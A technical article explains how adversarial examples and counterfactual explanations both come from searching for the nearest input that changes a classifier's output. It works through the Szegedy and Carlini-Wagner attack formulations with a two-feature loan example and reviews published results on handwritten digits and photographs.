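# Adversarial examples as penalised minimal perturbations, and the objective they share with counterfactual explanations

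## The smallest change that alters a classifier's decision

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gives a wrong answer. A counterfactual explanation states how an input would have to differ for the model to give another output, usually one that the person affected wanted. Security researchers study adversarial examples, mostly in images, while explainable AI researchers study counterfactual explanations, mostly in tables of personal data. Finding either one involves nearly the same calculation, a search for the nearest input that gets a different output.

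In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) studied a network that classifies small greyscale images of handwritten digits. For a given digit, they searched for the closest image that the network would put in another class. The altered digits looked almost the same as the originals, with pixels typically changed by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the network misclassified all of them.

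Suppose a bank's automated system turns down a loan applicant with an annual income of £30,000. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes telling her that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. She learns what would have changed the decision, but nothing about the inside of the model. Explanations of this kind now have some legal standing in Europe. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a customer whom an Austrian mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. According to the court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result, but merely handing over the algorithm would not be enough.

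### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier takes a list of numbers, the input x, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. The entries of x are its features. For the digits, the features are 784 pixel brightnesses and there are ten classes. For the loan, the features might be income, savings and debts, and the classes are acceptance and refusal.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the two steps a neural network usually takes to classify an input. It first computes one unbounded number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, giving numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, which people treat as probabilities. The classifier picks the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. The decision boundary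 is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest probability and the classifier's answer switches.

A loss measures how far a model's output is from a specified output. During training, the specified output is the correct label, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss. A search for an adversarial example or a counterfactual keeps the weights fixed and changes the input. The searcher chooses a target class as the specified output, and the misclassification loss falls as the model's output approaches that target. A common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the target's probability. It is 0.69 when the target has a probability of one half, and close to 0 when the model is nearly certain of the target. The misclassification loss does not depend on the true label of the changed input, so its value is the same whether the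 change has fooled the classifier or the classifier is right about the new input.

Most searches choose which way to move by using the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per feature, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that feature increases and the others stay fixed. For a short step of a given straight-line length, moving against the gradient lowers the loss most. Modern classifiers are differentiable, so these slopes can be calculated with little computation, and Wachter and colleagues give this as the reason counterfactuals are efficient to compute.

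In a targeted search, the changed input has to land in one named class (this 3 must become an 8), while in an untargeted search it can land in any class other than the original. With ten digits, the smallest untargeted change is the smallest of the nine targeted ones. The loan applicant has a target, acceptance, but because there are only two classes, the targeted and untargeted searches are the same.

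### Four ways to measure a change

Write x' for the changed input and δ = x' − x for the perturbation, the list of changes feature by feature. Four measures of its size recur in the literature:

- L0 is the number of features that change at all, however far each one moves.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, |δ₁| + |δ₂| + …
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …).
- L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest single change, max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …).

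The two fields tend to measure the size of a change with different norms. Teaching slides from SLDS at LMU Munich, *Adversarial Examples and Counterfactual Explanations*, give L2 and L∞ as examples for adversarial examples, and L0 and L1 for counterfactual explanations. Counterfactual explanations need to change few features because a bank customer, for example, can do little with advice to adjust forty things slightly, whereas an adversarial example can change a thousand pixels as long as the changes are invisible.

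These four measures are conventions, and nobody has shown that any of them is the right one. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance measure matches human judgements of similarity perfectly. Counterfactual methods often minimise the effort of making the change in the real world, and *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) describes that effort as highly specific to the domain and the use.

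### Working definitions

The glossary in NIST (2025), from the US standards agency, defines an adversarial example as a "modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior" in a deployed model. "Misclassification" implies a right answer that the model has missed. The body of the document also gives a looser description, in which adversarial examples are samples that resemble the original and change the prediction to one the attacker chose. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines an adversarial perturbation as the minimal change sufficient to alter the model's label, without reference to a right answer. The ordinary sense is the narrower one, an input changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong, but it is disputed whether the error belongs in the definition.

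Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement of this form: the model returned score p because certain variables had certain values; if those variables had had other values, and everything else had stayed constant, it would have returned score p'. Ideally, the new values differ from the old ones as little as possible. An optimiser produces a list of numbers rather than a statement. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) calls the changed input a "counterfactual" and the plain-language statement that someone can then write about it a "counterfactual explanation".

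Researchers also disagree about how adversarial examples relate to counterfactual explanations. Wachter and colleagues call the smallest adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name", but Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two are different by definition.

### Spam filters, neural networks and loans

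Adversarial examples became famous through image classifiers, but research on them began earlier. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to work on spam filters in 2004, ten years before its commonly accepted start. That work showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could get it past a linear filter and leave the message readable.

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) already states the minimal-change problem in full. A spammer starts from the email that makes the best sales pitch. Every alteration makes it less effective, some more than others (removing the product's name hurts a lot), and the spammer wants the version that loses the least effectiveness while still getting through the filter. Lowd and Meek were mainly interested in how a spammer could find that email by sending test messages, without seeing the filter's weights.

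Szegedy and colleagues extended the question to deep neural networks in 2013 and coined the term "adversarial examples". NIST credits a group led by Biggio with independently discovering in the same year that gradients make the search for such examples effective.

Wachter and colleagues approached the problem from law and philosophy. They took the idea of a "closest possible world" from work on counterfactual statements, especially David Lewis's, and noted that many optimisation techniques from the adversarial literature would apply directly. The nearest precedent they found in machine learning was Martens and Provost's method for finding words to delete from a web page so that a classifier stops labelling it "adult".

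### A two-feature example

A very small classifier is enough to show how the choice of distance affects the answer. It has two features and one score,

score(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.8,

and it accepts when the score is positive. The features could be an applicant's income and savings on some rescaled axis, or two pixels; the arithmetic is the same. Take the input x = (0.2, 0.3). Its score is 0.6 + 1.2 − 2.8 = −1, so the classifier refuses. If the score is the acceptance logit minus the refusal logit, then −1 corresponds to a softmax probability of acceptance of about 0.27. The decision boundary is the straight line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 2.8, where that probability is one half. The gradient of the score is (3, 4) everywhere.

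To reach the boundary, the perturbation has to add exactly 1 to the score:

3δ₁ + 4δ₂ = 1.

Infinitely many perturbations do this. The shortest under L2 runs along the gradient, because any movement perpendicular to it adds length without changing the score. So δ = t(3, 4) for some number t, and substituting that into the equation gives 9t + 16t = 1, or t = 1/25. The change is (0.12, 0.16), which has length √(0.0144 + 0.0256) = 0.2 and moves the input to (0.32, 0.46). Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the general rule for a linear classifier with weights w as δ = −score(x) · w / ‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the L2 length of the weights (here 5).

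The L1 distance counts a unit of change equally in every feature. Changing x₂ by one unit moves the score by 4 points, compared with 3 for x₁, so the smallest change is (0, 0.25), which moves only x₂. Lowd and Meek generalise this to features with different penalties per unit of change, where the smallest total penalty can be achieved by changing only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to penalty. If the penalty for x₂ were twice that for x₁, the ratios would be 2 for x₂ and 3 for x₁, and the change with the smallest penalty would move x₁ alone, by 1/3.

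The L∞ norm measures only the largest change to any feature. When one feature moves, the other can move just as far without increasing the norm, so the smallest perturbation moves both by the same amount m. Then 3m + 4m = 1, so m = 1/7, or about 0.143.

| Measure minimised | Change (δ₁, δ₂) | Point reached | L1 size | L2 size | L∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | (0, 0.25) | (0.2, 0.55) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
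| L2 | (0.12, 0.16) | (0.32, 0.46) | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| L∞ | (0.143, 0.143) | (0.343, 0.443) | 0.286 | 0.202 | 0.143 |

Each of the three changes is the smallest only by its own measure. L0 counts how many features change, so it ranks equally every change that moves x₂ alone by 0.25 or more or x₁ alone by 1/3 or more. The nearest accepted input therefore depends on how the size of a change is measured, as well as on the classifier and the applicant. Someone has to choose that measure, and the choice determines whether the applicant is told to raise only their savings or both their savings and their income.

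For L1, L2 and L∞ alike, the distance from a point to a flat boundary is the absolute score divided by the size of the weights, measured in the dual norm. Mangasarian (1997) applied this result to linear classification in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, and Audet, Hansen and colleagues (2004) restate it in *Exact Solution of L∞-norm and L2-norm Plane Separation*. The dual of L1 is L∞, so the divisor is the largest weight, 4. L2 is its own dual, which gives 5. The dual of L∞ is L1, which gives 3 + 4 = 7. The absolute score here is 1, so the distances are 1/4, 1/5 and 1/7.

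The same formula may explain why images are so easy to attack. Suppose a linear classifier takes 784 pixels as input, every weight is 4, and the score is again −1. If only one pixel changes, it still has to move by 1/4, which would be easy to see. If all the pixels change together, each needs to move by only 1/3136, less than a tenth of the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image. Real weights are not uniform, but the L∞ distance shrinks in the same way whenever many features each contribute a little.

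Strictly speaking, none of these points is a solution. Acceptance needs a positive score, and the score at (0.32, 0.46) is exactly 0. There is therefore no smallest successful change, only a limit that successful changes can approach as closely as one likes. In practice, one goes slightly past that limit. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues enlarge the final perturbation by 2%, which here gives a perturbation of (0.1224, 0.1632) and a score of 0.02.

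A neural network's boundary is usually curved, so the formula is only approximate and holds only near the current input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built the DeepFool algorithm on this formula. It treats the network as linear around the current input, takes the L2 step described above, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the label changes. They acknowledge that the procedure is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation.

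*Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) tests whether a perturbation could be the smallest L2 change, which must end on the boundary and meet it at a right angle, as (0.12, 0.16) does in the example. DeepFool's perturbations often fail this test, so they are not always the smallest. Passing would not prove that a change is minimal, since several points on a curved boundary can pass. Szegedy and colleagues had already judged the exact problem too hard to solve in general, and used a weighted penalty instead of requiring the label to change.

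## From a hard constraint to a weighted penalty

Szegedy and colleagues wrote the search for an adversarial example as a minimisation with two constraints. Given an image x with m pixels and a target label l, find the perturbation r that solves

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to

1. f(x + r) = l
2. x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

Here f(x) is the label the classifier gives to x, r is the paper's symbol for the perturbation δ, and ‖r‖₂ is its L2 length. The first constraint requires the classifier to give the changed image the target label. The second is the box constraint, which keeps every pixel between black and white. If the classifier already gives x the label l, the solution is r = 0.

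### Why the label constraint is hard

A gradient method can handle the length and the box, but not the label. The label stays constant until the input crosses a decision boundary, and then it jumps. In the two-feature example, moving the applicant from (0.2, 0.3) to (0.25, 0.35) raises the score from −1 to −0.65, which is closer to acceptance, but the label is "refuse" at both points. The slope of the label is zero everywhere except on the boundary, where it is undefined, so the label gives a search starting from a refused point no direction toward acceptance. Carlini and Wagner give a similar reason for abandoning the constraint, which they call "highly non-linear".

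The set of successful inputs can also be non-convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points can pass outside it. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (Tabacof and Valle, 2015) points out that the untargeted problem is non-convex even for a linear classifier. Such a classifier gives each class a convex region, and an untargeted search has to leave the region of the original class. The space outside a convex region is usually not convex. For example, two altered 3s that both fool the classifier can sit on opposite sides of the region of 3s, with an ordinary 3 halfway between them. A search that only moves downhill may therefore leave the region on one side when another side was nearer. For a linear classifier, naming a target removes this difficulty because the target's own region is convex, but in a deep network that region need not be convex.

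### Replacing the label with a loss

A penalty method drops a constraint and adds a term to the objective that punishes breaking it. Szegedy and colleagues used the network's own loss for this term, evaluated at the target label:

minimise a‖δ‖² + loss(x + δ, l) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^m.

The box stays as a hard constraint, and the weight a sets how heavily distance is penalised. Their paper calls this weight c, a letter kept here for a weight on the loss. It prints the distance as |r|, which later authors read in different ways. Carlini and Wagner restate it as the squared L2 distance, while *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of attacks and defences, leaves it unsquared. The squared distance has zero gradient at δ = 0, so the first step follows the loss alone. The unsquared distance slopes upward as soon as δ moves away from 0, and in the two-feature example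 any weight above about 3.66 would stop the search from leaving x. The calculations below use the squared distance.

*Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) argues that the loss is an appealing penalty because it is never negative and measures the gap between the output and the target in the same way as training did. Most importantly for the search, the loss has a slope even where the label is constant. With two classes, the cross-entropy for acceptance is ln(1 + e^(−score)). The small move from (0.2, 0.3) to (0.25, 0.35), which left the label unchanged, lowers this loss from 1.31 to 1.07.

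Cross-entropy is an unusual penalty, though. A textbook penalty, such as the margin loss, falls to zero once the constraint holds. Cross-entropy is still positive on the boundary and keeps falling beyond it, so extra confidence lowers the penalty even after the label has changed. Depending on a, the minimiser can land short of the boundary, on it or well past it. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that penalty methods do not guarantee a point that satisfies the original constraint. One therefore has to solve the problem for some a, check the label, and try again with another a.

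### The solver

For each fixed a, Szegedy and colleagues ran an optimisation method called L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden-Fletcher-Goldfarb-Shanno). How far to step against the gradient depends on the curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes. A full table of curvature has one entry for every pair of input values, which comes to 614,656 entries for a 784-pixel digit and about 21 billion for the 146,523 input values of OverFeat, an image network that Tabacof and Valle attacked. L-BFGS stores the last few steps and the change in gradient that each one produced, and estimates the curvature from those without building the table.

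The version for problems with a box comes from Byrd, Lu and Nocedal, in *A Limited-Memory Algorithm for Bound-Constrained Optimization*. Each iteration goes as follows:

1. Build a quadratic model of the objective around the current point, from the gradient and the stored steps.
2. Follow the direction of steepest descent, holding each variable at its limit once it gets there, until the model stops falling. Fix the variables that are at a limit.
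3. Minimise the model over the variables that remain free, and cut the move short if it would leave the box.
4. Try the move on the real objective and shorten it until the objective falls far enough. Then compute the new gradient and update the stored steps.

Storage grows only linearly with the number of variables. Tabacof and Valle, who reimplemented the attack, stored 15 past steps and allowed at most 150 iterations. They note that an image has few enough variables to optimise with methods that use curvature, whereas the networks of the time had up to hundreds of millions of weights to train.

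### Which way the weight runs

Szegedy and colleagues put the weight on the distance, then say they search for the smallest positive weight at which the minimiser gets the target label. These two choices are inconsistent. A smaller weight penalises distance less, which makes the target label easier to reach but the perturbation larger. The smallest successful perturbation therefore comes from the *largest* weight at which the minimiser still gets the target label.

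The two-feature example shows this exactly. Write p for the probability of acceptance at the changed input. Setting the gradient of the objective to zero gives

2aδ = (1 − p)(3, 4),

so the perturbation again runs along (3, 4). Put δ = t(3, 4). The score is then −1 + 25t, and t has to satisfy

2at = 1 / (1 + e^(−1 + 25t)).

On the boundary, t = 1/25 and the right-hand side is one half, which gives a = 6.25. For other weights, we solve the equation numerically.

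| Weight on distance, a | Equivalent weight on loss, c = 1/a | Change (δ₁, δ₂) | L2 length | Score | Probability of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | (0.086, 0.114) | 0.143 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| 6.25 | 0.16 | (0.12, 0.16) | 0.200 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | (0.291, 0.388) | 0.485 | 1.42 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 10 | (0.519, 0.692) | 0.866 | 3.33 | 0.97 |

At a = 6.25 the penalised problem gives the shortest perturbation found earlier, (0.12, 0.16). At a = 1 the applicant is accepted comfortably, but the change is more than twice as long as necessary. There is no smallest successful weight. As a shrinks towards zero, the solution approaches (1, 1), the most confidently accepted point in the box, which is 1.06 away from the start.

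The most likely explanation is a slip in the notation, because the instruction is correct if the weight multiplies the loss. Dividing the whole objective by a gives ‖δ‖² + c·loss with c = 1/a. This has the same minimiser, and its smallest successful weight is c = 0.16. Tabacof and Valle search for the lowest weight on the loss that succeeds, and observe that a weight of zero always fails because the distortion then shrinks to nothing. Carlini and Wagner also move the weight to the loss in their own attack.

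Some later papers repeat the mismatch. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* keeps the weight on the distance and describes raising that weight until the search succeeds. In the example, this search would never end if it started from a = 10, because every increase pulls the solution back towards the original input. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), another review, also weights the distance but says only that one varies the constant to find the closest successful image, which is correct whichever term carries the weight.

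To find the weight c, Tabacof and Valle start with a very small value and double it until the attack succeeds, then repeatedly halve the interval between a weight that fails and one that succeeds. They start each new run of L-BFGS from the last solution to save time. In the two-feature example, the attack fails at c = 0.1 and succeeds at c = 0.2 with a length of 0.231. Halving the interval then gives successes at 0.175 (length 0.212) and 0.1625 (length 0.202), approaching 0.16. The L-BFGS attack in the *attacks module* of CleverHans, a software library of attacks, also runs a binary search over the constant, with five steps by default.

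### Is the method exact for convex losses?

Szegedy and colleagues state that their penalty method would find the exact answer if the loss were convex, but that it is only approximate for neural networks because their losses are non-convex. Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya (2019) repeat the claim in *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning*. The claim is true for cross-entropy with two classes but can fail with three or more.

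Suppose δ* minimises the penalised objective and has loss τ. No shorter perturbation can have a loss of τ or less, because its objective value would then be below the minimum. So δ* also solves a constrained problem exactly: it is the shortest perturbation that brings the loss down to τ. If the loss is convex, every τ between the starting loss and the lowest attainable loss is reached for some value of a, and a downhill search will not get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global.

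With two classes, "the loss is at most τ" can mean the same as "the label is l", because the cross-entropy is at most ln 2 exactly when the target has at least half the probability. With three classes, no single value of the loss separates success from failure. The target can be the most probable class with a probability of 0.4 (against 0.3 and 0.3) but fall short with 0.45 (against 0.5 and 0.05).

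A third option for the bank is enough to produce an error. Let the classifier accept, refuse, or refer the application to a loan officer, with these logits:

- accept: 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.8
- refuse: 0
- refer: 4x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.9

At (0.2, 0.3) the logits are −1, 0 and −1, so the classifier refuses. Moving along (3, 4) does not alter the "refer" logit, because 4·3 − 3·4 = 0. The nearest point on the boundary of acceptance is therefore still (0.32, 0.46), where "accept" and "refuse" tie at 0 and "refer" is a full point behind. The loss is convex, since all three logits are linear. But the condition for a minimum of the penalised objective is now

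2aδ = p(refuse)·(3, 4) + p(refer)·(−1, 7),

where (−1, 7) is the "accept" weights minus the "refer" weights. The second term pulls the solution sideways. Lowering the "refer" logit raises the probability of acceptance, and so lowers the loss, even though "refer" was never what stood between the applicant and the loan.

The largest successful weight is now about 7.05, and it gives a perturbation of roughly (0.084, 0.187), with a length of 0.205 instead of 0.2. Its distance penalty is 0.015 higher than the true nearest point's, but its loss is 0.032 lower, so its total is lower. No other weight gives a shorter successful perturbation, because larger weights fail and smaller ones give longer perturbations.

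An extra 2.5% of length would hardly matter to an attacker. The tilt might matter more to the applicant, because x₁ now rises by 30% less than in the shortest change, and x₂ by 17% more. The size of the tilt depends on how much probability the irrelevant class has. If the "refer" logit were nine points lower, the tilt would nearly disappear. The margin loss would avoid it here, because it compares the target only with the highest-scoring other class.

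### The 2013 experiments

The caveat about convexity applies to some of the classifiers Szegedy and colleagues attacked. Three of the six handwritten-digit models they reported were linear, with a softmax over ten classes, so their losses were convex in the input. The distortions found for these linear models are still upper limits on the true minimum rather than exact values.

The linear models differed in weight decay, a training penalty that keeps the weights small. Two other models were networks with two hidden layers, and the last was an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input) with a softmax classifier on top. For each model, the researchers measured the average distortion needed to reduce accuracy on the training images to 0%.

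| Model | Error on unaltered test images | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder with softmax | 1.9% | 0.086 |

Distortion here is the root-mean-square change per pixel. Multiplying it by √784 = 28 gives an L2 length of about 1.6 to 3.9. Accuracy on ordinary digits evidently did not protect a model. The two networks with the lowest test error needed some of the smallest changes, while the linear model that needed the largest change misclassified one in five test digits.

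Random noise caused far fewer errors than the adversarial distortions. Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Noise of standard deviation 0.1, which is similar in size to the adversarial distortions for the two-layer networks but still larger, caused no errors in either network.

Geometry accounts for much of this gap. Noise is spread over all 784 directions, so it typically has to be about 28 times as long as a perturbation along the gradient to shift a linear score by the same amount.

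The changes to photographs were even smaller. Szegedy and colleagues altered images so that AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, labelled them "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, less than two brightness steps in an 8-bit image, and they report choosing the examples they show at random. Other models also misclassified some of the altered digits. When the changes made for one two-layer network were amplified to a distortion of 0.1, another two-layer network trained on entirely different images misclassified 43% of the digits, compared with 2.7% for noise of the same size.

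Szegedy and colleagues were puzzled that networks which generalise so well could fail on inputs very close to nearly every image. They suggested that adversarial inputs might be extremely improbable yet dense, like the rational numbers among the reals, so an ordinary test set would almost never contain one.

Tabacof and Valle tested whether adversarial images are isolated points. They made 125 for each of three classifiers, added random noise to each image 100 times at each of several strengths, and recorded the new labels. Noise had to be considerably stronger than the original adversarial distortion to move all the images out of the adversarial regions, so the regions that the attack finds have some width. The unaltered images kept their labels under much more noise than the adversarial ones did, so the adversarial regions are less stable than those around ordinary images.

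## Choosing the misclassification loss and the distance

Szegedy and colleagues replaced the label constraint with their networks' own training loss. Carlini and Wagner asked whether another loss would find closer adversarial examples, and compared seven. For a target class t, they wanted a loss f such that

f(x') ≤ 0 if and only if the classifier gives x' the label t.

With such a loss, the constraint f(x + δ) ≤ 0 can replace the label constraint without changing the problem, because it holds exactly when the attack succeeds. Carlini and Wagner then moved f into the objective, minimising the distance plus c · f(x + δ) while keeping the box constraint.

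The condition fixes where the loss reaches zero but not how steeply it falls before that point, and the steepness turned out to matter a great deal.

### The seven candidates

Here pₜ and zₜ are the target's probability and logit, and pᵣ and zᵣ are the highest probability and logit among the other classes (r for rival). The softplus function, ln(1 + eᵘ), is a smooth version of max(u, 0). It equals ln 2 at u = 0, so two of the losses subtract ln 2.

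| Loss | Formula as printed | At most zero exactly when the target wins? |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 − cross-entropy | No, the sign is wrong |
| f₂ | max(pᵣ − pₜ, 0) | Yes |
| f₃ | softplus(pᵣ − pₜ) − ln 2 | Yes |
| f₄ | max(0.5 − pₜ, 0) | Only with two classes |
| f₅ | −log(2pₜ − 2) | No, the logarithm is undefined |
| f₆ | max(zᵣ − zₜ, 0) | Yes |
| f₇ | softplus(zᵣ − zₜ) − ln 2 | Yes |

Four of the seven losses meet the condition if a tie counts as a win. The logit margin f₆ is the margin loss from the previous section.

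Cross-entropy falls as the target gains probability, so f₁ as printed rises, and minimising it would drive the search away from the target. Reversing the sign gives cross-entropy minus 1, which still fails the condition because, with natural logarithms, it reaches zero at a target probability of 1/e, or about 0.37, and a class with that probability may or may not be the most probable.

A target probability above the 0.5 threshold in f₄ is sufficient for the target class to win, but not necessary. In the earlier example, where the target wins with 0.4 against 0.3 and 0.3, f₄ is still 0.1.

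The probability pₜ is at most 1, so 2pₜ − 2 is never positive and f₅, which takes its logarithm, is undefined everywhere. The simplest fix is −log(2pₜ), which reaches zero when pₜ is one half. But this is cross-entropy minus a constant, so it has the same gradient as the sign-corrected f₁, and the two should perform almost identically. They did not in the experiments, so the code probably used a different formula for at least one of them.

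### The comparison on handwritten digits

Carlini and Wagner tested every loss with each of three ways of keeping pixels in range, on 1,000 random instances from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. For each instance they ran 20 steps of binary search for c, each with 10,000 iterations of Adam, a gradient method that adapts its step size for each variable. The results below are for one of the three ways, change of variables, and show the mean L2 distortion with the success rate in brackets.

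| Loss | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁, cross-entropy | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| f₂, probability margin | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| f₃, smoothed probability margin | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| f₄, probability threshold | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| f₅, as run | 1.97 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
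| f₆, logit margin | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| f₇, smoothed logit margin | 1.96 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

The means cover only successful attacks. With a random target, the probability margin has a lower mean than the logit margin (3.22 against 3.47), but it failed on 56% of the instances, presumably the harder ones. Its mean falls as the targets get harder because fewer difficult cases remain in the average. Cross-entropy, which Carlini and Wagner call the worst performer of all, is the worst only among the losses that always succeeded.

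The distortions in this comparison are probably squared lengths. Carlini and Wagner's final L2 attack uses the logit margin, and its perturbations have a mean length of 1.76 on MNIST with random targets; 1.76² is about 3.1. If so, the perturbations found with cross-entropy were about 12% longer than those found with the logit margin, rather than 25%.

### Why logits work better than probabilities

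The softmax function flattens out when one class's logit is far above the others. Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from an original image to its adversarial version for the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The target class's logit changed almost linearly along the line, with a correlation above 0.9, so the target's probability followed an S-shaped curve. The average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰, or one millionth, at the original image and about 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example.

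No single weight works at both ends of that path. The weight must be very large to get the search started, but once the gradient grows, the loss outweighs the distance and the search moves in whatever direction reduces the loss fastest. When Carlini and Wagner tried weights from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, the average weight for f₄ was 10⁶.

The two-feature classifier shows the same problem if we multiply both its logits by 14. Every decision stays the same, and the nearest accepted point is still 0.2 away. But the applicant's probability of acceptance drops from 0.27 to less than one in a million, and that probability rises about 300,000 times more steeply at the boundary than at the applicant's position. With f₄ and the squared L2 distance, the boundary point is the best solution for any c above about 0.08, but a downhill search from the applicant's position stalls almost where it began unless c is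 above about 180. If the loss uses the logit margin instead, the slope is 70 all the way to the boundary, so the search reaches the boundary for any c above 0.006.

Carlini and Wagner apply the same argument to cross-entropy, but it does not fit. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the gradient. For a target t it is

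(pₜ − 1)∇zₜ + the sum of pᵢ∇zᵢ over the other classes,

where ∇ means the gradient with respect to the input. At the original image pₜ is close to 0 and the original class has a probability close to 1, so the expression is nearly the gradient of the logit margin. It vanishes only when the class named in the loss already has nearly all the probability. That is a problem for untargeted attacks, which start from a confident correct answer and try to raise its loss.

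Cross-entropy may have produced more distortion because it is also affected by irrelevant classes, like the "refer" option in the bank example. The smoothed logit margin f₇, which did almost as well as f₆, equals cross-entropy minus ln 2 when there are two classes. With ten classes, the only other difference is that f₇ ignores every rival except the strongest. Rounding errors could also have contributed to the distortion if the code computed the softmax before taking the logarithm, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

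### The confidence parameter

The logit margin is flat once the target draws level, so the search has no reason to go past the boundary. For their attacks, Carlini and Wagner lowered the floor from 0 to −κ:

f(x') = max(zᵣ − zₜ, −κ), with κ ≥ 0.

The loss now keeps falling until the target leads by κ. In the original two-feature example, κ = 1 requires a score of 1 instead of 0. If c is large enough, the change doubles from (0.12, 0.16) to (0.24, 0.32), and the probability of acceptance rises from 0.5 to 0.73. Since κ is in logit units, a given value is a weaker requirement for a network with larger logits.

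The longer perturbation is more likely to transfer, meaning that it also fools a model other than the one used to find it. This matters to an attacker who cannot see the target model's weights but can train a similar model. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks, each on half of the MNIST training images, and tested the adversarial examples from one on the other. The success rate rose roughly linearly as κ increased from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%.

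### Three attacks for three distances

The L2 attack minimises the squared L2 distance plus c times the loss above, with κ = 0 unless the attacker wants the adversarial example to transfer to other models. Gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, so Carlini and Wagner also start it from several random points in a ball around the original image. The ball's radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far.

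L0 has no useful gradient, so the L0 attack uses the L2 attack repeatedly to work out which pixels it can leave alone:

1. Allow every pixel to change, and run the L2 attack.
2. At the adversarial example it finds, multiply each pixel's change by the slope of the loss for that pixel. The product estimates how much the pixel contributed.
3. Restore the pixel that contributed least to its original value and freeze it there.
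4. Run the L2 attack again on the remaining pixels, starting from the previous solution. Repeat until the attack fails, and keep the last success.

In the two-feature example, the L2 attack first finds (0.12, 0.16). The first feature contributes 3 × 0.12 = 0.36 to the score and the second 4 × 0.16 = 0.64, so the attack freezes the first. The next run finds (0, 0.25). Freezing the second feature as well would leave nothing to change, so the attack ends with one changed feature, which is the minimum here. In general, the attack finds a set of pixels that it cannot shrink further, though a smaller set may exist. The printed rule selects the lowest signed product, which would freeze the most helpful pixel, because helpful changes make the loss fall. The stated purpose requires selecting the product with the smallest absolute value.

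L∞ has a gradient, but only for the largest change. If one pixel has moved by 0.5 and another by slightly less, the distance term pushes back on the first and ignores the second. The second can then overtake the first, and the search swings back and forth between them. Carlini and Wagner replaced the L∞ term with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + the sum of max(δᵢ − τ, 0) over all pixels.

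The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the attack succeeds with every change below τ, the search multiplies τ by 0.9 and runs the attack again from the last solution. It stops when some change exceeds τ. The δᵢ in the formula should be an absolute value, since otherwise a pixel could darken without penalty. In the two-feature example, the smallest L∞ change that succeeds is 1/7, or about 0.143. The attack succeeds at τ = 0.150 and fails at 0.135, so it ends within about 5% of that minimum.

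All three attacks succeeded on every image that Carlini and Wagner tried. With random targets on MNIST, the L0 attack changed 16 pixels on average, against 45 and 56 for two versions of the previous L0 method, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). JSMA starts with no changed pixels and adds them greedily. For the easiest target, the L2 attack's mean perturbation length was 1.36 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, against 2.11 and 0.85 for DeepFool. The gain was smaller for L∞, and a simpler iterative method found slightly smaller changes for the easiest CIFAR-10 targets (0.0078 against 0.0092).

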